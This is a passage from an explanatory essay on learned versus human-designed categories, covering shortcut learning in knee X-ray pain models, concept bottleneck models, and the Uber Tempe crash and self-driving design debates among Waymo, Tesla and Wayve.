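A comparison with MRI scans is stronger evidence, because MRI shows cartilage and other soft tissue that X-rays do not. Experts had scored MRI scans for 22% of the observations. On those knees, the experts' MRI scores and the X-ray features together predicted pain with an R² of 0.16, while the learned score reached 0.20 using the X-ray alone.

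### How much of the racial gap is in the knee

A network that could tell a patient's race from the X-ray could shrink the racial gap without learning anything about knees. It would predict more pain for Black patients because Black patients in the training data had reported more. But the network was doing more than recognising patients' demographics, because the learned score predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial, income and education group. Its coefficient fell only from 0.94 to 0.83 when the researchers held all three traits constant.

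These tests don't fully explain the 43%. In the equation above, adding the severity measure reduces the gap by c times the difference between the groups' average severity. The subgroup tests show that c reflects a real link with pain among similar patients, but not why the average scores differ. If the network both measured damage and detected race, it would pass the subgroup tests, and part of the 43% would still come from detecting race rather than measuring damage.

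In another experiment, run for a different reason, the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with five networks whose training sets were the same size but included Black patients. The network trained without Black patients reduced the racial gap by about a fifth, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. It could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, so direct detection of race is unlikely to explain that reduction. It could still have used signs linked to low income, which was more common among Black patients (63% against 34%).

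On average, the five networks trained on diverse patients reduced the gap 4.9 times as much as the grade did. The researchers conclude that diverse training data let a network learn causes of pain it would otherwise miss. That is plausible, but the same improvement would appear if those networks had partly learned to detect race. If the researchers are right, a learned score has the same weakness as the old British grade, since both depend on whose knees were used to develop them.

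The choice of measure could affect who gets treatment. The researchers simulated a rule that considers a knee for replacement if the patient has severe pain and the X-ray looks severe. When the five-level learned score replaced the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, even though the total number of knees classed as severe stayed the same. The simulation can't show whether those patients would benefit from surgery. The researchers also couldn't say which features of the knee the network used, so a surgeon would know that the network predicted pain but not what to repair.

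### Beer, beans and clinics

If nobody knows which features a network uses, those features may have nothing to do with the knee. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily this happens by training networks of the same basic design, on X-rays from the same collection, to predict which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. The networks reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person with the trait higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

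Nothing in a knee joint plausibly shows whether a patient dislikes beans, so the networks were using shortcuts. The most obvious shortcut is to recognise the clinical centre. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), Koback, Hill and colleagues report that a network could identify, with over 95% accuracy, which centre had taken one of these X-rays. The centres' patients differed in their demographics and outcomes, so a network that recognises the centre can guess a patient's diet better than chance.

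The network could also use cues other than the clinic. Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be double edged sword in medical research* lists race, gender and the model of X-ray machine among them. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* adds that a network could learn the year of the X-ray. It also quotes Hill as saying that when the team blocked one cue, the network learned another that it had previously ignored. Hill, Koback and Schilling conclude that pre-processing the images cannot simply remove the problem.

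That conclusion also casts doubt on an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (2023). In it, Hill, Byrum and colleagues predicted pain from the same collection with an R² of 0.14. They cropped each image to a 14-centimetre square around the joint, partly to stop the network from using marks specific to one clinic. The network flagged 404 of the 710 test knees that were painful despite a grade of 0, but only 13 of the 88 that had a grade of 4 and little pain. They took this as evidence that an X-ray contains more information about pain than the grade captures. The results agree with the 2021 study, but they come from the same patients and clinics, so any shortcut in the collection could have affected both.

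### Which checks answer the objection

The 2021 team had anticipated some of these problems. Four of their checks bear on shortcuts, and each could miss something.

| Check | Result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Train on four recruitment sites, test on the fifth | R² of 0.13, against 0.10 for the grade | Shortcuts that work at every site, such as signs of body weight |
| Hold constant site, visit, age, sex, weight, smoking, drinking and other traits | Coefficient fell from 0.94 to 0.77 | Traits that nobody recorded |
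| Compare patients of similar weight for their height | Learned score beat the grade in all four weight bands | Shortcuts unrelated to weight |
| Map which parts of the image affect the prediction | The joint and its surroundings mattered most | Differences in image quality that also affect the joint |

Testing on sites left out of training is the best answer to Hill's objection, because a network can't learn to predict pain from a clinic's particular markers without data from that clinic. At those sites, the learned score still accounted for 31% of the racial gap in pain on average, compared with 7% for the grade. But all the sites belonged to one study and followed one protocol, so they resembled each other more than unrelated hospitals would.

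The maps are much weaker evidence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) notes that the networks that predicted bean avoidance also came with maps like these, which were spurious. A map shows where a network is sensitive but not what it has detected there. For example, one X-ray machine may produce slightly sharper pictures than another, and the difference will show in the joint as well as at the edges.

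The five-level test and the comparison with known features can't distinguish a new sign of disease from a shortcut, such as recognizing the clinic. A score based entirely on the clinic would also sort knees differently from the grade, and bony spurs wouldn't explain it. Both a new sign and a shortcut should fall within the 27% that known features leave unexplained.

Pain often starts in the joint, whereas avoiding beer has no plausible effect on it, so these results don't show that the pain score is mostly a shortcut. But we can't tell from a model's accuracy alone whether it relies on one. The 2023 pain network had an AUC of 0.78 for extreme pain, not far above the 0.73 for avoiding beer.

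### Testing for shortcuts in other images

*RoentMod* (2026), a paper on chest X-rays, describes several established causes of shortcuts. Hospitals and wards differ in how their images look and in how many of their patients are ill. Networks can estimate age, sex and body size, which are linked to many diseases. Pacemakers, tubes and other devices in the image can also reveal that a patient has already been treated.

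Researchers can cover a shortcut when it is confined to one part of an image. Physics World describes networks trained to find abnormalities in X-rays. Of 500 maps showing where the networks focused, 89% highlighted the text labels that technicians put next to the body part. When the labels were covered, the focus moved to bones and other anatomy in 91% of maps, and the AUC rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.857. A network trained on the labels alone reached an AUC of 0.638, about the same as the AUC for beans.

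The opposite test removes the part of the image that doctors need. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blanked out the lungs in chest X-rays and trained new networks on what was left. These networks still had AUCs of at least 0.85 for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the angle of the X-ray had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.60. Networks trained on complete images performed better when given only the surroundings than when given only the lungs.

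Some of this may be legitimate, because fluid can show up outside the lung outline, so Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to read masked images. The results on their second dataset, of eye photographs, were more reassuring. Networks could hardly detect glaucoma with the optic disc removed (AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44, depending on the mask's shape), but reached an AUC of 0.78 with only the disc visible.

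The 2021 knee study masked one small region at a time to draw its maps. A stricter test would blank out the whole joint and retrain the network. If the network still predicted pain almost as well, most of the score must come from something other than the joint.

Automated tests can also look for shortcuts, but their results need careful interpretation. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 detection methods to embeddings of chest X-rays. Three reported a shortcut every time in artificial data that contained none. Of the other ten, three to five found traces of the patient's sex in one hospital dataset, and two or three did in another. Even a correct detection shows only that an embedding contains the information, not that a prediction depends on it.

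### Tests on patients from elsewhere

The most convincing test of a model uses new patients at hospitals that had no part in its training, but few knee studies do this. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (2026) reviewed 33 studies that predict how knees will worsen. Of these, 97% trained their models on data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and only 27% tested them on outside data.

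Accuracy can fall a good deal when researchers test a network on patients from outside the collection it was trained on. In *Simplifying Knee OA Prognosis* (2025), a network trained on the Osteoarthritis Initiative predicted the progression of arthritis with an AUC of 0.808 on patients from that collection and 0.709 on patients at a hospital in Taiwan. The drop could be due to shortcuts, real differences between the patients, or the way the hospital took its X-rays.

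No outside test of the 2021 pain score seems to have appeared, although suitable data now exist. *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes X-rays of 83,011 patients, 40% of them Black, from four hospitals, along with pain scores. Black patients reported an average knee pain of 4.7 out of 10, compared with 3.6 for white patients. Chavoshi (2025) used part of this dataset to study a related question, whether general-purpose medical embeddings can capture signs of pain as well as networks trained for that task.

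The Emory data would make an imperfect test. A program assigned the grades, and on an earlier dataset it had agreed with human readers only 76% of the time, so a weak result for the grade could be due to the program's errors. The pain scores are single numbers from routine care, often with a vague location such as "leg", whereas the Osteoarthritis Initiative asked about each knee in detail.

Using a firmer outcome, such as surgery, wouldn't necessarily help. In the review of 33 studies, models that predicted surgery had the highest median AUC, at 0.87, compared with 0.79 for worsening symptoms. But the review notes that surgery also depends on access to care. In the 2021 study, Black patients had 22% lower odds of knee surgery than other patients, even though they had more pain. A network trained to predict surgery could learn that pattern and give Black patients lower scores for the same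 damage.

### A finer scale for bone shape

The B-score, which Bowes and colleagues tested on the same group of people, is a learned scale with a much closer connection to the grade. It measures the shape of the thigh bone at the knee from an MRI scan. Software outlines the bone in three dimensions and summarises its shape as a list of numbers. The B-score is then

B = (x − m₀) · u / s₀

where x is the shape of the patient's bone, m₀ is the average shape in knees without osteoarthritis, u is the direction from that average to the average diseased shape, and s₀ is the standard deviation of the healthy knees along that direction. A score of 0 is a typical healthy shape, and a score of 3 is three standard deviations towards disease.

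Bowes and colleagues derived the typical diseased shape from the data, but people first had to decide which knees were healthy and which were diseased. The study used the Kellgren-Lawrence grade for this. Knees in the healthy group had a grade of 0 at four visits, and those in the diseased group had a grade of at least 2 at all four.

Repeat scans gave such similar results that the B-score could support 40 distinct levels, compared with the grade's five. But across 9,433 knees, its AUCs for pain, loss of function and later knee replacement were comparable to the grade's, and combining the two measures improved the AUCs only slightly. The five-level pain score predicted pain better than the grade, even though it had no more levels.

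Bowes and colleagues emphasise how much knees with the same grade can differ. Patients with a grade 3 knee had a 34% risk of at least moderate pain. B-scores among those knees ranged from about 0 to 6, and the risk was 17% at a score of 0 and 52% at 6. The 17% and 52% figures come from a curve fitted to knees of every grade, so they may exaggerate the differences within grade 3.

Comparing knees within grades still supports some use of the B-score. Among the more severe knees, the odds of moderate pain were 2.4 times as high in the top quarter of B-scores as in the bottom quarter, and the odds of later replacement were 2.6 times as high. Knees graded 0 or 1 showed no significant difference. The B-score is also the same whoever runs the software, which is valuable in drug trials. Two of the paper's authors worked for Imorphics, the company that supplied the software.

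### Prostate biopsies from randomised trials

Cancer studies can use outcomes that depend less on a patient's own report. Doctors commonly sort prostate cancers into risk groups based on tumour stage, the blood level of a protein called PSA, and the Gleason score, a pathologist's grade of how abnormal the tissue looks. In 2022 researchers compared these groups with a model trained on digitised biopsies and clinical records. They had data on 5,654 men from five randomised trials, with a median follow-up of 11.4 years.

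For men whose data was not used in training, the model ranked patients by outcomes such as cancer spread and death from the cancer more accurately than the risk groups did. The relative improvement ranged from 9.2% to 14.6%, which would raise an AUC of 0.70 to between 0.76 and 0.80. The trials took place at hundreds of centres, so a shortcut based on one hospital's slides would have given the model limited help.

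The model combined biopsy images with the Gleason score and other standard clinical measures. Its advantage therefore shows that the images contain useful information beyond the risk groups, but not that doctors could do without the grade. The main comparison was also between a continuous score and a few broad groups, so the advantage may come partly from the score's finer scale. Dividing the model's score into groups of matching size, as the knee researchers did, would show how much the finer scale contributes. Doctors may also want to know what the model detected in the tissue, which pathologists have worked out for one learned feature in another cancer.

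### Sleep stages with probabilities

In one case from sleep medicine, the named categories were useful but the hard boundaries between them were not. Technicians divide a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity into 30-second pieces and assign each to one of five stages: wakefulness, REM sleep (when most vivid dreams occur) or one of three levels of non-REM sleep. In type 1 narcolepsy these stages tend to mix, and signs of REM sleep can appear during wakefulness, but a single label for each piece hides much of this mixing.

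In 2018 researchers trained neural networks on about 3,000 recordings to give a probability for every sleep stage instead of a single label. A segment of a recording might be 55% REM sleep and 45% wakefulness, for example, where a technician would have to write "REM". The researchers used unusual overlaps between stages to build a marker for narcolepsy, which detected 91% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 96% of people without the condition. Adding a genetic test raised the second figure to 99%.

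The networks learned from technicians' labels and kept the stage names, but they dropped hard assignment, one of the six possible weaknesses of human-designed schemes. They could also score pieces as short as five seconds, so finer timing may have contributed to the result. A doctor who doubts the diagnosis can still find the minutes in which REM sleep and wakefulness overlapped and look at the original recording.

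## What deployed self-driving cars show

In the sleep recordings, a single label for each 30 seconds hid the moments when two stages mixed. Uber's experimental self-driving cars also gave each road user one label at a time. On 18 March 2018, one of them struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving system, with one employee at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had computed in the last seconds before the crash.

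### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

Uber's software sorted objects into four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", for anything it could not identify. It predicted an object's path from a goal that depended on its class and from its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it. The usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to follow the lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier tracking history.

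Uber's self-driving software assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could use a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The design did not account for jaywalking, although Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing away from junctions.

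| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
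| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Most times it changed her class, it treated her as a new object with no known movement and went back to predicting that she was stationary. When a class lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software assumed she was following the lane and predicted that she would move along the left lane, parallel to the car. She was walking across the lanes the whole time. 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

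The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision. By a rough calculation, it needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's own limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. If the software had predicted at that moment that the bicycle would cross the car's path, instead of following the next lane, ordinary braking might still have prevented the collision.

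### Was the list of categories to blame?

Much of the failure came from how the software used the classes. The sensors had recorded the woman's changing position for more than five seconds, and sideways movement can be detected without identifying the object. The software kept discarding this information because the label was uncertain. Passing on a probability for each class, as the sleep researchers did, would have removed the reason to discard it.

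Uber's repairs kept the named classes. The new software used an object's earlier positions even after its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. Uber reported that this version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber ran this test itself, and because the new version also included other changes, the result doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

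The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and bicyclists, might also have prevented the crash. Uber had switched it off, partly because the Volvo system's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also tested a standard Volvo of the same model on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

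The crash is good evidence that fixed categories can fail badly when everything later in the system depends on them. But it gives little reason to think a learned scheme would have done better, because nobody tested one on the same data, and better use of the human-designed categories would probably have been enough to prevent it.

The NTSB also found causes unrelated to categories. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. It still did not brake hard after the delay, because Uber had programmed it not to when braking could only make a crash less severe. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber had cut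 the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier, rarely reviewed videos of the operators and had no safety division. The NTSB also said that drugs may have impaired the pedestrian's judgment.

In the NTSB's view, a system under development was bound to misclassify things, and Uber's fault was in not preparing for it.

### How Waymo combines embeddings and names

Waymo described the design of its current robotaxis in December 2025. It has three main parts, all of them neural networks.

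1. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It has to be fast, since a person may step out from behind a parked car.
2. A vision-language model, which can process both pictures and text, works from the cameras. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and then fine-tuned it on driving data. It is slower and deals with rare situations that take some understanding. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire but the lanes around it are clear, and the model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.
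3. A world decoder takes in the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car.

Embeddings connect the parts of Waymo's system, and Waymo trains the whole system end to end, so errors in the final output also change what the encoder includes about each object. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, explained this design in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, saying that no list of variables is enough to make a good driver because driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer". The article suggests that the encoder probably resembles MoST, the research model that forecast movement better when it had learned tokens as well as boxes.

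The system also produces named objects, their attributes and elements of the road. Waymo gives three uses for them. The first is checking the car's decisions as it drives, since a program can compare a planned path with an explicit list of objects and lanes. The second is simulation, which takes less computation because Waymo can simulate traffic as a compact list of road users and signals, change one of them, and generate matching camera and lidar data only when needed. The third is feedback during training. If a simulated car crosses a lane boundary or comes too close to a cyclist, for example, a program can detect this from the named elements and lower the car's reward.

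For these purposes, the named layer needs only enough detail to state the rules that the car must not break. Other details that matter for driving, such as the bicycle that the label "pedestrian" leaves out, can still reach the decoder through the embedding.

### The validation layer

Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single network that goes straight from camera images to driving makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Part of his objection is that a company has to show that its cars are safe as well as make them safe. With separate parts, engineers who know what is in a scene can check whether the encoder found it all.

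Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes a further safeguard. A separate onboard system checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this system independent and says the company could not expand safely without it.

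It is unclear how independent the validation layer is of the driving model. Waymo's earlier post includes signals for validating paths among the decoder's outputs, and Waymo doesn't explain in either post whether the layer does its own object detection. If the layer relies on the same encoder as the driving model, a person whom the encoder misses could be missing from both. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument for systems with named parts had the same weakness, because it worked only if the parts rarely failed together. The layer is also partly learned, so people may not be able to read all of its rules.

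### The case for fewer hand-built interfaces

Tesla uses one large network. Elluswamy (2025), who leads AI at Tesla, said in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that it turns camera video and other data into the car's next action without "explicit perception" of vehicles or road boundaries. He said that the company used to build separate modules because they were much easier to debug, but that the interface between perception and planning was "very ill-defined" and could lose critical information. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) again argued against "artificial bottlenecks".

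Elluswamy supports this with videos. In one, a Tesla waits for a line of chickens to cross, including a straggler. In another, it reverses and drives around geese sitting in a puddle. He says writing an ontology (a formal list of categories) for what a bird wants to do is "basically impossible". A third video shows a car ahead skidding towards a barrier. The Tesla brakes before the car hits the barrier, even though the car is still moving out of the Tesla's way.

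These are examples of missing attributes. A box labelled "animal" does not show whether the animal is about to cross, and a box with a position and a speed may not show that a car is out of control. Elluswamy's example of a Tesla driving into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle is less relevant. He argues that nobody could write down how to weigh the puddle against the oncoming lane. That is a good argument for learning how to plan, but a learned planner could make the same choice from the labels "puddle" and "empty lane". Tesla selected all of these videos, so they show what the system can do but not how often it fails.

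Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of driving amounts to about two billion tokens of input, which the network has to reduce to roughly two outputs, steering and acceleration. With so much input, it could learn to brake because tree branches are shaking, the same kind of shortcut that let networks predict beer drinking from knee X-rays. Tesla addresses this by collecting examples of rare situations from its very large fleet.

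Wayve, a British company, makes a similar case. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, recalled that when the company started in 2017, the standard approach was to divide driving into components such as perception and planning and "largely hand engineer them". Wayve instead chose end-to-end deep learning, which Kendall called "the best way we know how to build an AI system". The company also argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities.

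### Can anyone check a single network?

Waymo objects that pure end-to-end systems risk "black box failures", in which nobody can work out how the car reached its decision. In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB could explain the car's behaviour because the software had recorded a class and a predicted path for each moment. If it had recorded only embeddings, investigators would have had lists of numbers and needed other tools to find out that the software had predicted a bicycle would stay in its lane.

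Elluswamy replies that Tesla's end-to-end network can also produce named outputs, such as vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, and can describe a scene in words. If the car does something wrong, engineers look for what the network failed to recognize. He compares these outputs to traces of the network's reasoning.

That helps, but the network produces the named outputs alongside the steering command, which doesn't have to depend on them. The network could label a pedestrian correctly and still base its steering on something else. Waymo's decoder has the same problem to the extent that it works from embeddings, but Waymo also uses named objects to check a path before the car follows it. A concept bottleneck would go further than either company's system by making the final decision depend only on named concepts.

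The two sides' approaches are more alike than their marketing makes them seem. Waymo also trains end to end, and it describes the industry's early specialised modules as "spaghetti" that becomes impossible to maintain at scale. It says it now uses data instead of "brittle human priors" to determine what is relevant. Understanding AI points out that Wayve's published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", although Wayve has released little about how it works. None of the three companies argues for a planner that receives only boxes and class names. They disagree mainly about how much a car needs named objects while driving.

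Waymo, Tesla and Wayve all have money at stake in the answer. Waymo sells rides in cars that carry lidar and radar and use detailed maps, and it needs regulators and passengers to trust them. Tesla sells cars without lidar, and Elluswamy told his 2026 audience, "you should definitely buy a Tesla". Wayve raised $1 billion in 2024, while telling investors that its approach was radically different from Waymo's. The companies' engineers may well be right about their own systems, but they are not neutral judges of their competitors' systems.

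### What crash rates can show

Waymo has the larger public record of driving with nobody at the wheel. In September 2026 it published an analysis of more than 270 million such miles, driven up to the end of June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer, which implies about 185 crashes compared with about 1,026 for the human benchmark. There were 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

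This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the roads where they operate. It can't show that embeddings are better than named categories, because it compares the cars with people. The cars have lidar and radar, see in every direction, follow a detailed map, and never drive drunk or look at a phone, so a Waymo that planned entirely from boxes might also beat the human benchmark. The total also covers several years of changing software, since Waymo reported its first million miles without a driver in early 2023. Quartz (2026) adds that analysts consider it a limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

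Comparing Waymo with Tesla would not settle the question either. Elluswamy says that over 10 billion miles, driving with Tesla's software was twice as safe as driving manually with active safety features. But nearly all of those miles had a person in the driver's seat who could take over, so the figure reflects the software and the driver together. The two companies' cars also differ in sensors, maps and operating areas. Waymo (2023) cautioned that a meaningful comparison between self-driving systems has to account for road types, traffic, pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation. Even with those adjustments, the comparison would be between whole cars and would not isolate the effect of learned categories.

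A fair test would keep the car, sensors, map and training data the same and change only what the planner receives. One version would get boxes and class names, and the other would get embeddings as well. Waymo could run both through its simulator, where other road users react to the car, and count collisions. The MoST experiments came close to this, but they measured forecasts rather than driving.

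### Recent recalls and investigations

We could in principle learn more from individual failures than from averages if investigators published the causes. Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo updated its software and issued a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the date when Waymo said all its cars had the new software. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

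Closed roads have been another problem. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the department did so because three of the cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, while another report gives 3,871.

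None of these reports identifies misclassification as the cause. A car that passes a stopped school bus may have failed to detect the extended stop sign, which would be a perception failure, or detected it and still chosen the wrong action, which would be a planning failure. The two would need different repairs. The validation layer is supposed to catch illegal manoeuvres, but it can enforce the school-bus law only if some part of the car has recognised a school bus with its sign out.

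A list of object classes handles police-directed traffic badly, because an officer gets the same label, "pedestrian", whether waving cars on or holding them back. In August, Waymo used the example of an officer giving hand signals at a collision to explain why its cars need a vision-language model. By November, it was recalling its cars because some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled.

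## Experiments that force a model to use named categories

In a concept bottleneck model, one part turns the sensor reading into scores for a list of named concepts, and another part makes the final prediction from those scores alone. Tesla's and Waymo's networks, by contrast, can output names that their driving does not depend on. Comparing the bottleneck model's accuracy with that of an unrestricted network estimates how much accuracy is lost by using only named concepts.

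In 2009, researchers built models that had to use named categories to recognise faces and animals, but end-to-end networks soon overtook them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues returned to the idea with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), and compared their performance with that of end-to-end networks on knee X-rays and photographs of birds.

### How the two parts learn

The model is

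ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

where x is the sensor reading, ĉ is the list of concept scores and ŷ is the final prediction. For a knee X-ray, ĉ might include scores for bony spurs and for a narrowed joint, and ŷ might be the arthritis grade. Training requires examples in which people have recorded both the true concepts c and the target y. Once trained, the model needs only the X-ray.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts.

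- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts from the image, and f learns to predict the target from the concepts that people recorded. The parts work together only after training.
- **Sequential:** g learns in the same way, but f then learns from g's predictions, so it can give less weight to a concept that g often gets wrong.
- **Joint:** both parts learn at once, and errors in the final prediction also change how g scores the concepts.

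Joint training minimises

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where L_Y is the error on the target, L_C is the error on each concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network whose "concepts" can mean anything. With a very large λ it behaves like the sequential version.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains that in all three cases, the finished model predicts the target from estimated concepts. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a resulting mismatch in the independent version, where f learns from true concept values but receives probabilities in use. It may have to interpret a spur score of 0.7 after seeing only zeros and ones in training.

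### Correcting a concept

If the model reports a bony spur that a radiologist can see is only an image artefact, she can set the spur score to zero, and f will recalculate the grade. She can't correct the grade this way in a network that predicts the concepts and the grade side by side, because changing a concept score there doesn't change the grade.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing some of the model's wrong concept scores with the recorded values. Accuracy rose well above that of an unrestricted network. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* develops more correction methods for both independent and joint models and reports qualitatively similar findings for the two.

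A correction changes the model's estimate of a concept, so the result shows how the model makes predictions, not necessarily how the disease works. Koh and colleagues use the example of swelling that often accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting a mistaken swelling score could make the predicted grade more accurate, but reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

### Knee grades and bird species

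The knee experiment used 36,369 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative and ten concepts that radiologists had recorded. The models predicted the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, with the two lowest levels merged. The bird experiment used 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Model | Error in knee grade | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
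| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Unrestricted network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Unrestricted network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The knee column gives the root mean square error, in grades. On knees the bottlenecks did slightly better than the unrestricted network, so using named categories doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. But the bottlenecks had also learned from ten extra labels per X-ray. When an unrestricted network received those labels as additional training targets, its error fell from 0.441 to 0.425, most of the way to the best bottleneck's 0.418. The extra labels may also explain why the bottlenecks needed far fewer X-rays to reach a given accuracy.

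More importantly, the knee grade was very easy to predict from named concepts. Radiologists assign it from the same listed signs, so a model that recovers those signs has nearly everything it needs. The result shows that a network can reproduce an expert's reasoning from the expert's own terms, but not that those terms are enough to predict a patient's outcome.

Pain is a harder test for models that must use named categories. The learned pain score from 2021 detected something beyond the features that radiologists had recorded. A bottleneck model limited to those features would have missed it, even if it scored every feature accurately.

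On birds, forcing every prediction to pass through the named attributes did reduce accuracy. The independent bottleneck's error rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than the unrestricted network's, and joint training closed about two thirds of that gap. Using the attributes only as extra training targets gave the best result, so the names were still useful for teaching the network.

The bottlenecks were probably held back by mistakes in estimating attributes from photographs, rather than by the attribute list itself. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up the noisy bird labels by majority vote, so if more than half the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled "black wings". This gave all photographs of a species the same attributes, so anyone with the correct attributes could look up the species, as long as no two species had the same list. But the bottlenecks got about four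 of the 112 attributes wrong per photograph. Training on attributes alone treats each mistake much the same, even though some attributes matter far more for separating two similar species. This problem comes from training the stages separately, so the obvious fix is to train them jointly.

The same labels make corrections look more effective than they would be in the field. Each corrected attribute gives the model information about the species that the photograph may not show, such as the colour of a hidden wing, which a birdwatcher looking at the same picture could not supply.

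Named concepts don't rule out shortcuts either. Koh and colleagues report that bottlenecks can perform better than unrestricted networks when conditions change between training and use. They also warn that a model can predict concepts accurately from spurious patterns if the test data contain the same patterns. A network that can identify the clinic could use it to predict "bony spur" as easily as pain.

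### Recognising materials by touch

Hogendoorn (2026), in *Toward Reliable and Interpretable Tactile Material Classification*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared two ways of identifying a surface's material by touch. Sensors recorded heat flow and skin temperature while a fingertip rested on the surface, force and indentation while it pressed, and friction and vibration while it slid. The networks had to choose between fabric, foam, metal, paper, sandpaper, vinyl and wood. These labels aren't derived from the concepts, because a surface's material doesn't depend on the adjectives people use to describe it.

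One route predicted adjective ratings before identifying the material. In a separate experiment, 20 people had rated each surface from 1 to 15 on eight scales, and Hogendoorn kept four of them: hot–cold, hard–soft, rough–smooth and sticky–slippery. A network learned to predict from the sensor signals how people's ratings would spread over the 15 points of each scale. A small second network then used the resulting 60 numbers to classify the material. The direct route processed the sensor signals with the same kind of network but classified the material without predicting ratings first.

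| Measure on the test recordings | Through adjectives | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.0% | 89.6% |
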